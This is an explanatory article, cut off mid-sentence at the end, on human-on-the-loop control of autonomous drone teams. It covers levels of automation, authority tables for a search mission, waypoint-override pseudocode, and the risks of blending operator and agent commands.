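# Human-on-the-loop control of autonomous drone teams

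## What human-on-the-loop control of a drone team is

In human-on-the-loop control, software runs machines by itself while a person watches and can step in. This lets one person, the operator, oversee several drones at once. Each drone has an agent, the software that chooses its actions whenever the operator does not. One simple way to step in is to set a waypoint, a position on the map that a drone must fly to.

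Ukrainian units adopted a system of this kind for supply flights in 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes it in *Multi-drone control* (2026). The operator marks an area on a digital map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS, which the enemy can jam. They all appear in one interface, where the operator switches between them with a click. The operator flies by hand only in the last minutes of the mission. The staggered take-off probably makes this manual flying easier, since drones that leave one at a time tend to arrive one at a time.

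The Da Vinci Wolves assault battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month, according to the ministry. The ministry does not give the number of deliveries or the size of the groups, or say whether the battalion also received more drones that month. The figure is decent evidence that the system works in the field, but only weak evidence of how much it helps. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) attributes Ukraine's interest in one-to-many control to a shortage of people. A regional recruitment office quoted in InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) says the supply system reduces the load on operators, but gives no measurements.

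### What happens if the operator says nothing

The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) describe the person as in, on or out of that loop. The quickest way to tell these arrangements apart is by what the drone does when the person gives no input.

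- Human in the loop: the drone waits. It takes no action until a person has approved it.
- Human on the loop: the drone carries on. The person receives status updates and can redirect it, but does not have to.
- Human out of the loop: the drone carries on, perhaps after some initial guidance, and does not depend on anyone being there to object.

Hobbs and Li recommend keeping a person in the loop for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend on-the-loop control where human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval, and out-of-the-loop control where regular communication is impossible. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a design for coordinating teams of air and ground robots under a strict form of in-the-loop control. The software cannot release a mission until a person has authorised it, and the authorisation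 applies only to the threat that prompted it.

An older pair of terms makes nearly the same distinction. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) contrast management by consent, where the software needs the operator's approval, with management by exception, where it announces a decision and gives the operator a chance to veto it. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) Under management by exception, silence counts as agreement. This is the weak point of on-the-loop control generally, because the software cannot distinguish an operator who agrees from one who is looking at a different drone.

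Designers try to narrow that gap with alerts. The *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) shows operators a running score and a threshold they can adjust. An indicator silently turns yellow as the score approaches the threshold. When the score crosses it, the indicator turns red and a chime sounds once. If the score stays high for more than ten seconds, a prompt starts to flash. Operators can ignore the display most of the time and still have a fair chance of noticing when something needs attention.

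One system can also change category during a flight. *AITL-WING-HITL* (Kuru, Worthington and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who is on the loop until the agent meets a situation it cannot handle and raises an alert. The operator is then in the loop, and returns to watching once the problem is over. The category can also differ between decisions. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), people check the plan before the robots act on it, while software monitors the robots as they carry it out. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a human as in or on "the loop" does little to convey who actually controls what. That seems right. A useful description of a system has to name the decision, what happens if the operator does not respond, and how long the operator has to object.

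### The layers of control and where a waypoint enters

Flying a drone involves decisions made at very different speeds. Cummings and colleagues describe them as nested loops, with motion control innermost, then navigation, then the mission. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. For example, a drone that cannot stay level cannot follow a route. For small drones, it helps to split motion control in two, which gives four layers.

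The innermost loop stabilises the drone. A quadrotor, the common drone with four propellers, would tumble within moments without constant correction, so software keeps comparing its actual tilt with the intended tilt and adjusts the motors. *STITCHER* (2025), a path-planning method tested on a real quadrotor, used a stabilising loop that ran 500 times a second.

The next layer keeps the drone on its path. A quadrotor moves sideways by leaning, so this layer measures how far the drone has strayed and calculates the tilt that will bring it back. In the car-park flights it ran 100 times a second. It is deliberately slower than the layer that controls tilt, because the drone has to reach one tilt before the next command arrives. *Controller Diagrams*, part of the documentation for the widely used PX4 autopilot, describes this cascade of slower and faster loops as standard.

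Tactical navigation determines where the drone goes over the next few seconds, such as which side of a building to pass and how much room to leave a neighbouring drone. In the quadrotor set-up of *Muninn* (2026), a method for speeding up learned path planners, the software planned a new short stretch of path ten times a second. It fitted a smooth curve through the path's waypoints and sent the drone's onboard controller a position on that curve 100 times a second. Mission planning is the level above tactical navigation and covers which area to visit, which drone to send and when to turn back. These decisions may be made every few minutes or once per flight.

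An operator's waypoint enters at the tactical navigation layer, where it replaces the agent's own choice of where to go next. The layers below work as before. Suppose the operator clicks once to send a drone to a point 300 metres away, and it flies at 10 metres a second. During the 30-second flight, at the rates just given, the software redraws the path 300 times, issues 3,000 position commands and makes 15,000 corrections to the tilt. Because the waypoint sets only the destination, the operator does not control the route the software takes to get there.

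Other commands enter at different levels of control. The Ukrainian operator's marking of an area for the whole group is a mission-planning command, while the hand-flying at the end acts on motion control. PX4 uses its position loop only when the drone is holding position or when the requested velocity along an axis is zero, so a nonzero velocity command skips the position loop, while a waypoint passes through it. A designer has to know where each command enters before writing the rules for whose command takes priority.

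### Learned policies and teamwork

An agent needs a policy, a rule for choosing the drone's actions from what it observes. Programmers can write one by hand ("if another drone comes within ten metres, climb") or have a computer find one by reinforcement learning, which Hobbs and Li compare to shaping behaviour with rewards and penalties. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a higher score for better results. Over many trials, it adjusts the policy towards actions that lead to higher scores.

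The result is typically a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings. Engineers can inspect every setting and still not know why the network steers a drone left, so Hobbs and Li treat it as in effect a black box. The network also produces an action for any observation, including those unlike anything in its training, and it may not indicate when an observation is beyond what it can handle reliably.

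In a team, each drone's best action depends on what the others do. The Ukrainian system handles this centrally by calculating all the routes together. In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), each aircraft in a simulated team instead runs a copy of the same policy on its own observations: its motion, the direction of its goal, the aircraft around it, and messages from teammates, which can arrive late or not at all. Each aircraft also receives a general course, such as "left flank" or "disperse". During training, a second network with access to the whole simulated world estimates how well things are going. The aircraft don't use this network after training. Researchers call this approach centralised training with decentralised execution.

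A central planner can check the routes against one another before anyone takes off, but it needs radio contact to change them. Drones with local policies can respond to each other when contact with the operator fails, but nobody knows their combined path in advance. When an operator moves one of these drones, this also changes what its neighbours observe and may change what they do.

The GURU results show that training can improve a drone team's success at its mission without making it safer. Grosvenor and colleagues counted a run as a success if at least half of the team's aircraft reached the objective. On 256 scenarios new to the policy, success rose from zero early in training to 48% at the end, and a repeat on fresh scenarios gave 43%. In a separate comparison between two versions, success rose from 56% to 70%, but the share of scenarios with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%.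 The prototype treated the distance between aircraft as one factor among others, so a policy could get better at the mission while flying aircraft closer together. These tests were simulations with a simplified model of radio interference, so the percentages are weak evidence about real aircraft. But in general, a policy improves at whatever its training rewards, and its safety improves too only if the designers have made sure of that.

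### Taking turns or mixing commands

Shared autonomy is any arrangement in which a person and an agent both shape what a machine does. In supervisory control, they take turns. Cummings and colleagues, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, define supervisory control as a process in which the operator intermittently receives feedback from a computer and sends it commands. For example, a waypoint set by the operator overrides the agent's own commands for a time, and then the agent resumes control.

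In blended control the computer mixes the two commands continuously. The simplest recipe is a weighted average,

u = αh + (1 − α)a,

where h is the operator's command, a is the agent's, u is what the drone carries out, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the operator has full control and at α = 0 the agent does. Some cars do something similar when they add a little steering force to the driver's own to keep the car in its lane. Blending can smooth out a shaky hand. It can also go badly wrong when both commands are sensible and incompatible. If a tree stands straight ahead, and the operator steers 30 degrees to the left while the agent steers 30 degrees to the right, an equal blend flies into the tree.

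A more basic objection to blending for teams is that it needs steady input from the operator, who can give that to only one drone at a time. Taking turns lets the operator deal with one drone and leave the rest alone. It also makes it easier to tell afterwards whose command a drone was following when something went wrong.

### Why on the loop and not in it

One reason to keep a person involved is that software cannot judge every situation. *HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising fleets of robots, is based on the observation that no general measure reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will still make sense once it is under way. Kuru and colleagues likewise call on the operator only when a situation is too complex or unusual for the agent. An operator may know things that the drone's observations would not reveal, such as that a field is full of people today or that the delivery no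 longer matters. Another reason is that a person can answer for a decision in a way that software cannot, which matters most when weapons are involved.

*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) lists reasons operators can still give drones bad commands: they cannot see well, lose track of where things are, get distracted, or are reckless. It proposes that software treat an operator's command as a request and check it against safety constraints before and during execution.

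Some evidence favours having the person approve everything. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and colleagues review, operators of up to four drones performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more when the software needed their consent than when it merely allowed a veto. But if each drone needs an approval every 30 seconds, an operator has seven or eight seconds for each decision with four drones, and three seconds with ten. Cummings and colleagues warn that requiring consent can overload operators in this way, and they report other work in which management by exception improved performance at scheduling tasks for several drones. Flying by hand takes still more attention, and *HECTOR* notes that remote piloting scales poorly as the number of robots grows, because both workload and delay increase.

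People react too slowly to control any of the inner layers. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, and the stabilising loop in the car-park flights would have made about 125 corrections in that time.

Radio links are the remaining limit. When the link fails, a drone that needs approval for each step can do nothing useful, but a drone with its operator on the loop can continue. Grosvenor and colleagues cite a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. The operator cannot intervene until the link returns, so in practice the human is out of the loop during that time, and the designers have to decide before take-off what the aircraft will do.

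## Dividing decisions between the operator and the agents

Designers can settle most questions of control before take-off by listing every decision the team will make and assigning each one. In a search, the list includes the area to cover, each drone's route and speed, the separation between drones, whether to track a person, whether to release a payload such as a first-aid kit, and whether to abort a flight. For each decision, the designer writes down:

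- who proposes an action
- who, if anyone, must approve it
- who can veto it
- what the drone does if the operator does not respond, and after how long.

It helps to split broad decisions first. "Tracking a person" could mean circling above them, alerting the other drones or sending a second drone with a life ring, and each may need a different rule.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) lists 17 questions that designers of emergency-response drones can ask future users. Some cover which decisions the agents should normally make alone, what information they need, and how safety, ethics, regulations or a lack of trust limit them. Others cover what would prompt the operator to step in and whether a drone should obey a command whatever its own sensors show. The questions also cover what extra support the operator needs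 when the agents do less. Someone who suddenly has to fly several drones by hand, for example, may need all-round camera views. Agrawal and colleagues recommend using interviews, prototypes and field studies to find the answers, because users can't foresee every situation just by thinking about it.

### Levels of automation

The best-known vocabulary for dividing decisions comes from work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated them in roughly this form:

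1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
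9. The computer acts, and its own rules determine whether it informs the person.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The important boundary for drone teams is between level 5, management by consent, and level 6, management by exception, where the operator's silence counts as agreement. On-the-loop control mostly uses levels 6 and 7, because an operator who is never told what the drones have done can hardly supervise them.

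Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A search drone might film a riverbank and pick out warm shapes without help, suggest dropping a life ring but wait for approval, and then fly to the drop point by itself. To choose the levels, a designer first considers how the automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, skills and complacency (the habit of trusting a machine without checking it), and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

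The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, calls studies of levels of autonomy "counter-productive" in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) because they concentrate on the computer and neglect how it works with its operator. Such studies also wrongly imply that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission. In a briefing, the board recommended abandoning efforts to define levels. It proposes instead to assign each function to a person or a computer, and to vary the assignment with the phase of the mission and the rank of the people involved.

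This is a good argument against giving a whole drone a single number. A "level 6 drone" might allow a veto over its route but not its payload, and the label would not show the difference. The argument is much weaker against using the scale for one decision at a time. An engineer can build from a specification such as "level 6 for a change of route, with 20 seconds to veto." Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected.

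Even for single decisions, the scale covers only cases where the computer proposes and the person approves or vetoes. In drone teams, the operator often proposes and the software vetoes, as when an operator sets a waypoint inside a no-fly zone and the software refuses it. The scale also describes one person and one computer, so it doesn't cover the choice of which of five drones should go. Writing down who proposes, approves and vetoes covers these cases.

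### From waypoints to guiding the whole team

The experience of a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, shows which decisions an operator can usefully give up. The team competed in the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA competition in which a single operator sent robots underground to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Most of the team's robots drove or walked, but it also used drones. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (Hudson, Talbot et al., 2021) describes how the operator's job changed over four field trials.

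In April 2019 the robots could only follow waypoints, so the operator had to choose every destination. By August the robots could explore by themselves, but the operators still tended to use waypoints, which they had tested for longer. Using waypoints made the operators dependent on a poor radio network. They spent much of their time repairing it, partly because the robots kept driving over the relay nodes.

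At an unfinished nuclear power plant in February 2020, the operator mostly chose a starting point and let the robot explore from there. Robots lost contact with the base for up to ten minutes at a time, but they kept working and returned to radio range to deliver their data. However, the robots coordinated poorly. After delivering its data, a robot often failed to return to the area it had been exploring, and the robots bunched up near the entrance.

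For a trial in caves that September, the team added an auction that let the robots divide up tasks, such as exploring a passage, while the operator set priorities. Each robot's bid depended on the task's reward, reduced according to how long the robot would take to finish, and the highest bidder got the task. The operator could add a task without choosing a robot for it, or draw a region on the map to raise or lower the priority of all the tasks inside. Higher-priority tasks took precedence regardless of reward. When the operator called one robot home, another took over its tasks.

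Hudson and colleagues say the team made the change because directing every robot overloaded the operator and underground radio links were too unreliable for constant commands. They also report that the robots with the most autonomy available at each event scored the most points. This is only weak evidence that autonomy helped, since the team may have given the most autonomy to its best robots. With this approach, CSIRO tied for first place at the final in September 2021 with 23 points and lost only because its last find came later than the winner's, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022).

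A later experiment with CSIRO's robots tested the operator's contribution more directly. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran twelve half-hour searches with ground robots, and an operator was free to direct the team in six of them. The directed teams found 90 of 96 objects and the undirected teams found 81. In the directed runs, the robots spent 70% of the time working autonomously on tasks or priorities that the operator had influenced.

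The difference was largest on a course where an added obstacle had created a narrow passage. The directed team found 14 objects there and the undirected team found 7. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have got the robots through. On another course, the undirected robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the directed team. The experiment used two expert operators and no drones, so it doesn't show how large the benefit would be for a drone team. But it supports letting the agents choose routes and having the operator set waypoints where they get stuck.

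### Approval or a timed veto

CSIRO's operators kept one decision throughout, which was whether to report a find. The competition limited the number of reports, allowing 45 for 40 hidden objects in the final round, and the detection software raised many false alarms, so a person checked every detection before submitting it.

These checks took time in the experiment by Robinson and colleagues. Operators who were also directing the robots took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. When they could not direct the robots, they took 1 minute 8 seconds to look and 31 seconds to submit. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because each operator did the directed run first and then saw the same objects again on the same course. Nobody had told the operators to report as fast as possible, either. Even so, delays can become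 very long when one person has many things to do. In the first run, a robot detected a mannequin survivor after 43 seconds. The operator looked at the detection more than ten minutes later and reported it after nearly fourteen.

Requiring approval can also cause a team to lose correct finds. At the August 2019 event, the robots detected two objects that the operator, faced with many false alarms, failed to report. In one run at the power plant, the ground robots sent 13.3 detections a minute, which overwhelmed the operator. The team then set the software to send only detections with higher confidence scores, which reduced the rate to between five and seven a minute. But a strict threshold can hide real objects, and the team missed one in the caves for this reason. A better remedy was to have the software recognise repeated sightings of the same object, which cut the number of detections one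 robot sent by 70%.

A timed veto limits the delay, but allows through any mistake that the operator does not look at in time. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the probability that an agent's proposal is wrong, d the probability that an operator who looks at a wrong proposal rejects it, and q the probability that the operator looks before time runs out. The share of proposals that turn into uncaught errors is then:

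- with approval: p(1 − d)
- with a timed veto: p(1 − qd).

The veto therefore lets through an extra pd(1 − q) errors per proposal. In Robinson and colleagues' first run, the operator looked at only 3 of the 15 detected objects within 30 seconds, so q for a 30-second veto would have been 0.2. Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong and an operator who looks catches 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, approval would let through 5 errors and the veto 41.

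A visible countdown would probably make operators look sooner, so the figure of 41 is pessimistic. The model also overstates how well approval works, because it assumes that operators check just as carefully under both arrangements. An operator who has approved 200 correct proposals in a row may barely look at the next one. This is a reason to require approval only for a few important decisions.

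Whether the extra errors matter depends on the decision. Thirty-six poor routes would waste some of a search team's flying time, and the operator could correct them along the way, but dropping 36 parcels in the wrong place would be a much bigger problem. Designers can sometimes avoid choosing between the operator and the drone by letting the drone start with a reversible action while it waits for approval of anything more serious.

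### Permissions that change during flight

DroneResponse, the rescue system that Agrawal and colleagues were developing with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, and others, works this way. When a drone detects a possible victim in a river, it starts tracking them and prompts the operator to confirm the sighting, so it keeps the victim in view while the operator studies the picture.

An operator can change how much freedom a drone has. Each drone has a role, such as searching, tracking or delivering, and each role comes with a set of permissions that the software checks before an agent makes a decision. A drone with permission to track unconfirmed victims starts tracking as soon as its vision software reports high enough confidence, while a drone without that permission has to wait for a person to confirm the sighting. An operator might grant the permission after the drone has identified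 several objects correctly, and revoke it in weather that the vision software was not trained to handle.

Changing a permission affects future decisions, but the operator can also affect the current one by supplying information or giving a command. Suppose a drone has found someone in the water and must decide whether to request a life ring from another drone. It compares how long the delivery would take with how long the rescue boat is expected to take. If the operator knows that the boat will be late, they can correct its arrival time and let the drone reconsider. If the operator can see that overhanging branches would block the delivery, it makes more sense to give a command.

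Permissions can also restrict safety features that are normally automatic. A DroneResponse drone with a low battery first raises an alert and later flies home, but an operator can forbid it to leave during a critical task. The US Navy suggested a more extreme case in searches for people who fall overboard. If a drone that can float finds someone and no other help is nearby, the software automatically disables its return function. The drone stays until its battery runs out, then lands on the water and acts as a beacon. The operator can switch the return function back on.

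When a drone that is tracking someone needs to leave, it looks for a replacement among the others. The operator can overrule the choice by assigning a different drone. In the design, this command also cancels the tracking drone's search. Without that step, two drones might leave their search areas to do the same job. Any command that replaces a team decision needs similar care, because the agents may already be acting on the old one.

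The permission model is a promising design, but Agrawal and colleagues had not yet implemented it or tested it in flight. They checked it by applying it to a firefighting scenario, using notes from earlier meetings. They also cite research in which frequent changes in the agents' autonomy made operators less aware of the situation and forced them to keep reassessing what the agents would do. Operators should probably change permissions only occasionally, and the display should always show which ones are active. An expiry time would also help keep a permission granted in clear weather from staying in force after fog comes in.

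### An authority table for a five-drone search

Suppose one operator and five drones are searching woodland for a missing walker. All the drones have thermal cameras, and one carries a parcel containing a blanket and a radio. The table gives one reasonable way to divide the decisions. The times are illustrative, and a real team would need to test them.

| Decision | Proposes | Must approve | Can veto | If the operator does not respond |
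|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search area | Operator or agents | Operator | Safety software | Drones stay in the current area |
| Which drone searches where | Agents | Nobody | Operator | Agents' division stands |
| Route | Agent | Nobody | Operator, by setting a waypoint | Drone flies the agent's route |
| Speed | Agent, within a fixed limit | Nobody | Operator, by lowering the limit | Drone flies at the agent's speed |
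| Separation | Operator, above a fixed minimum | Nobody | Safety software | Current separation applies |
| Tracking a possible person | Agent | Operator, after three minutes | Operator | Drone saves the images and position, then resumes its search |
| Dropping the parcel | Operator or agent | Operator, after viewing live video | Safety software | Drone keeps the parcel |
| Returning with a low battery | Agent | Nobody | Operator, within 30 seconds | Drone returns and another takes over its area |
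| Aborting one flight | Operator, or agent after a fault | Nobody | Nobody | After a fault, drone returns or lands |

Dropping a parcel needs the operator's approval because nobody can undo an injury it causes, and a few minutes' delay will usually do less harm. With weapons, approval alone does not guarantee that a person has meaningful human control, which requires enough understanding and influence to answer for the use of force. Routes need no approval because a bad one has minor consequences and the operator can correct it with a waypoint.

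The three-minute limit on tracking prevents false alarms from stopping the search. If each drone had a false alarm after every ten minutes of searching and the operator never responded, the team would lose 3 of every 13 minutes, or 23% of its time. With no limit, all five drones could end up circling false alarms such as warm rocks. Over a river, a drone should keep tracking until another can replace it, because a person in the water may drift away as soon as the drone leaves.

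The table also has to change when the team finds the walker. In the river-rescue procedure that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the operator confirms the sighting, checks that the tracking drone has enough battery, and calls the other drones home. After that, decisions about dividing the search area no longer matter, and a low battery on the remaining drone becomes much more serious.

The rules also have to cover a lost link. An operator who never received a proposal has not agreed to it, so the veto countdown should start only when the operator's display has confirmed that the message arrived. For each decision, the drone needs a separate instruction to follow if no confirmation comes. For example, it can continue along its route and return when its battery is low, but it should not drop the parcel.

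Finally, the designers need to rank authority for cases where commands conflict. Hobbs and Li describe such a ranking for a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last even though it was the system's purpose, and the system took over only after a pilot would normally have acted. For the search team, a suitable order would put the minimum separation above the operator's waypoint, and the waypoint above the agent's route. If the operator sends two drones to the same clearing, both should go there, but the software should keep them apart.

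## Building a waypoint override

A drone's software needs a rule that puts an operator's waypoint ahead of an agent's route when both commands arrive at the same time. Cogment, an open-source platform from the Montreal company AI Redefined, uses a priority list. In *Human-Machine Teaming For UAVs*, El Moujtahid, Gottipati and colleagues (2023) describe a drone simulator they built on Cogment, in which a person can take over from a software agent during a flight. Each drone has its own list of controllers. If a higher-ranked controller issues a change of speed or direction, the drone carries it out and ignores those below it.

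Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, used this platform to study how people and learned agents defend an airport against an intruding drone. In its hybrid mode, each defending drone has two controllers. A waypoint follower at the top of the list steers towards the next waypoint in a queue. A learned agent below it always has a command ready. An override then works like this:

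1. The queue is empty, and the agent flies the drone.
2. The operator selects the drone on a map and clicks on a destination, which adds a waypoint to the queue.
3. The follower starts issuing commands, which displace the agent's. The drone takes the shortest path to the waypoint that its flight dynamics allow.
4. When the drone arrives, the follower removes that waypoint and heads for the next one.
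5. When no waypoints remain, the agent flies the drone again.

Islam and colleagues state outright that control goes back to the agent when no waypoints remain. How this happens is an inference. El Moujtahid and colleagues describe a follower that "consumes waypoints" and a list in which higher commands override lower ones. Together, these suggest that a follower with an empty queue issues no command, so the agent's command gets through, but neither team says so directly. In pseudocode:

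```
every control step, for each drone:
    for controller in [waypoint_follower, learned_agent]:
        command = controller(drone)
        if command is not NONE:
            send command to drone
            stop looking

waypoint_follower(drone):
    while queue is not empty and drone is within R of first waypoint:
        remove first waypoint
    if queue is empty:
        return NONE
    return command that steers towards first waypoint
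```

The software could instead reassign the drone explicitly whenever the queue fills or empties. The two designs would look the same to an operator until the waypoint follower crashed. Explicit reassignment could then leave the drone with no working controller, whereas with a priority list the agent would take over at once. The priority list fails more gracefully, but the operator would see the drone abandon its waypoint for no apparent reason, so it needs an alert that distinguishes a broken follower from a finished queue.

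NONE must also mean "no command", not "zero speed". A follower that returned zero speed after its last waypoint would still be overriding the agent, and a quadrotor would hover there until somebody noticed.

Designers can add more controllers to the list. For example, a collision-avoidance controller could rank above the waypoint follower and issue commands only when another drone comes too close, so that keeping the minimum separation takes priority over reaching the operator's waypoint. Recording which controller's command was used at every step also helps. Cogment already stores the activity of every agent and operator, so an investigator could work out afterwards who was flying.

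### Adding, deleting and expiring waypoints

The distance R, at which a waypoint counts as reached, has to suit the drone. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) used 7.5 metres for a small research vessel moving at one knot, or about half a metre a second. If the software checks position once a second, a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 10 metres between checks. With R below 5 metres, it could fly straight over a waypoint without registering it.

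Fixed-wing drones, the type Islam and colleagues simulated, cannot stop or turn on the spot. Their tightest turn has a radius equal to speed divided by turning rate, which is about 19 metres at 10 metres a second and 30 degrees (0.52 radians) a second. If the operator clicks on a point 19 metres to one side, the drone can circle it indefinitely without getting any closer. The software should either use a larger R or have the drone fly away first and come back in a straight line.

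In the airport interface, operators can add as many waypoints as they like and delete any from a side panel. Deleting the last remaining waypoint releases the drone early, which is useful when an operator has guessed wrongly about where the intruder is going. An interface should also offer a single command that clears the queue and sends the drone to a new point, since an operator in a hurry may forget that the drone still has old waypoints to visit.

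Neither team mentions an expiry time for waypoints, but a real system should have one. If a strong headwind or a building keeps a drone from reaching its waypoint, the follower will keep issuing commands and the agent will never get control back. A reasonable limit is the expected flight time plus a margin. For a waypoint 200 metres away at 10 metres a second, that might be 20 seconds plus a 10-second margin. The display should warn the operator before the time runs out, so that control doesn't return to the agent unexpectedly. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses what the agent does once it has control again.

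Some waypoints become outdated much sooner. In the airport simulation, the defenders can disable the intruder only from within 10 metres, and the intruder can fly 10 metres in a second. An operator who places a waypoint where the intruder will be has to predict its arrival to within about a second. For moving targets, it would make more sense for the operator to click on the target and the software to keep updating the destination.

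### How the other drones react

In Islam and colleagues' system, operators set waypoints for each drone separately. Redirecting all five defenders therefore takes at least ten clicks, two per drone, one to select it and one to place its waypoint. *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for a team of searching robots. The operator can switch to any robot and take over while the rest follow their own policies. Control is limited to one robot at a time on the grounds that controlling several at once would quickly overload a person.

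The airport platform also has two higher layers that could reduce the clicking. In one, a person or an agent assigns targets to drones. The layer above it marks areas of interest. An operator who wants three drones to investigate a hangar could mark the hangar and let the software choose which three, much as CSIRO's operators raised the priority of a region.

Diverting one drone may also leave a gap, and whether the others fill it depends on what they can observe. Each defender in the airport study receives only 12 numbers, which give its position relative to the intruder and to the restricted zone over three time steps. It receives nothing about its teammates, so if the operator sends one defender away, the other four fly exactly as they would have anyway. This makes them predictable, but none of them will cover for the missing drone.

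A policy that does observe teammates can adapt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones to collect data from sensors on the ground. Each drone observes the nearest unvisited sensors and the nearest working teammates. When a drone fails, the software removes it from its teammates' observations, and the survivors divide the remaining sensors among themselves. The teams stayed effective after losing members. Training with failures gave no consistent benefit, probably because the drones had already learned to work in teams of different sizes.

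A diverted drone is harder to handle than a lost one. Its teammates still observe it, so they may leave it work that it won't do. One remedy is to remove it from the data the others use to divide the work, but keep it in the data they use to avoid collisions. This would probably suit a policy like Lamenza and colleagues', although the drones lost in their work never came back, and a diverted drone does.

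*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies team members that keep acting but stop following their policy. During training, software chooses critical moments to make one agent malfunction, either by acting at random or by doing as much harm as it can. Teams trained this way coped better with malfunctions in several simulated games. A drone flying to an operator's waypoint also stops following its policy, although the operator has presumably sent it somewhere useful.

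In other tasks, the teammates should follow the diverted robot. In *HI-GVF* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the operator draws a path for one firefighting robot, and the operator's intention spreads to its neighbours over their radio links. Each robot combines this intention with its own choice of fire, and a formation rule keeps the group together. The robots need to stay together because one robot cannot put out a fire alone, and a robot that strays too far loses contact. Zhu and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on physical robots. The system would be a poor choice for the woodland search, where one waypoint could pull all five drones out of their search areas.

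### Blending the commands instead

With a priority list, each command comes entirely from one source. With blending, the drone instead follows a weighted average of the operator's and agent's commands, where α is the operator's weight. An equal blend of two safe commands can cause a crash, as the tree example showed. Changing the weights helps less than one might expect.

Suppose a building 20 metres wide stands 40 metres ahead. The operator steers 30 degrees left and the agent steers 30 degrees right, and both courses are safe. The building covers the headings within about 14 degrees of straight ahead. Counting left as positive, the blended heading is 30α − 30(1 − α), or 60α − 30 degrees. The drone hits the building if this heading lies between −14 and 14 degrees, which happens for any α from about 0.27 to 0.73, nearly half of all possible weights.

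Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces the problem to averaging, which treats the operator and the software as if each had exactly one acceptable course. If the operator wants to pass on the left and the software rates that side almost as highly as its first choice, both should go left. Trautman proposes estimating the probabilities of many possible paths for the operator, the robot and the obstacles, then choosing the most probable combination. He shows that linear blending is a restrictive special case of this method. Unlike a priority list, however, the method needs a good model of what the operator is likely to do.

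Simulations of robot arms support the theory. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes software that searches for as many different kinds of outcome as possible, including collisions. The software produced 69% of the possible kinds with linear blending and 47% with a planning method called hindsight optimisation. These figures measure the variety of outcomes, not how often the arm crashed, so they are only indirect evidence that blending is more dangerous.

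Engineers can make a blended command safer by adjusting it afterwards. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blends commands for a robot arm, then adjusts the result to keep the arm away from obstacles. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study with ten people, the adjustment reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles without making it worse at its task. Participants also trusted the system more with the adjustment. The software solves the safety equations only approximately, so it doesn't guarantee that the arm will never come too close.

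A cruder safeguard is to ignore any unsafe command from the operator. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) gives a thought experiment in which this goes wrong. A robot is in a corridor full of people waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and tells the robot to go straight ahead. The safeguard doesn't have this information, so it rejects the command because people are still in the way. The robot moves to the side and gets caught between the crowd and the lift.

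Blending is more useful as a short transition to manual control. Christensen and colleagues' vessel combines an automatic command m with an operator's joystick command h:

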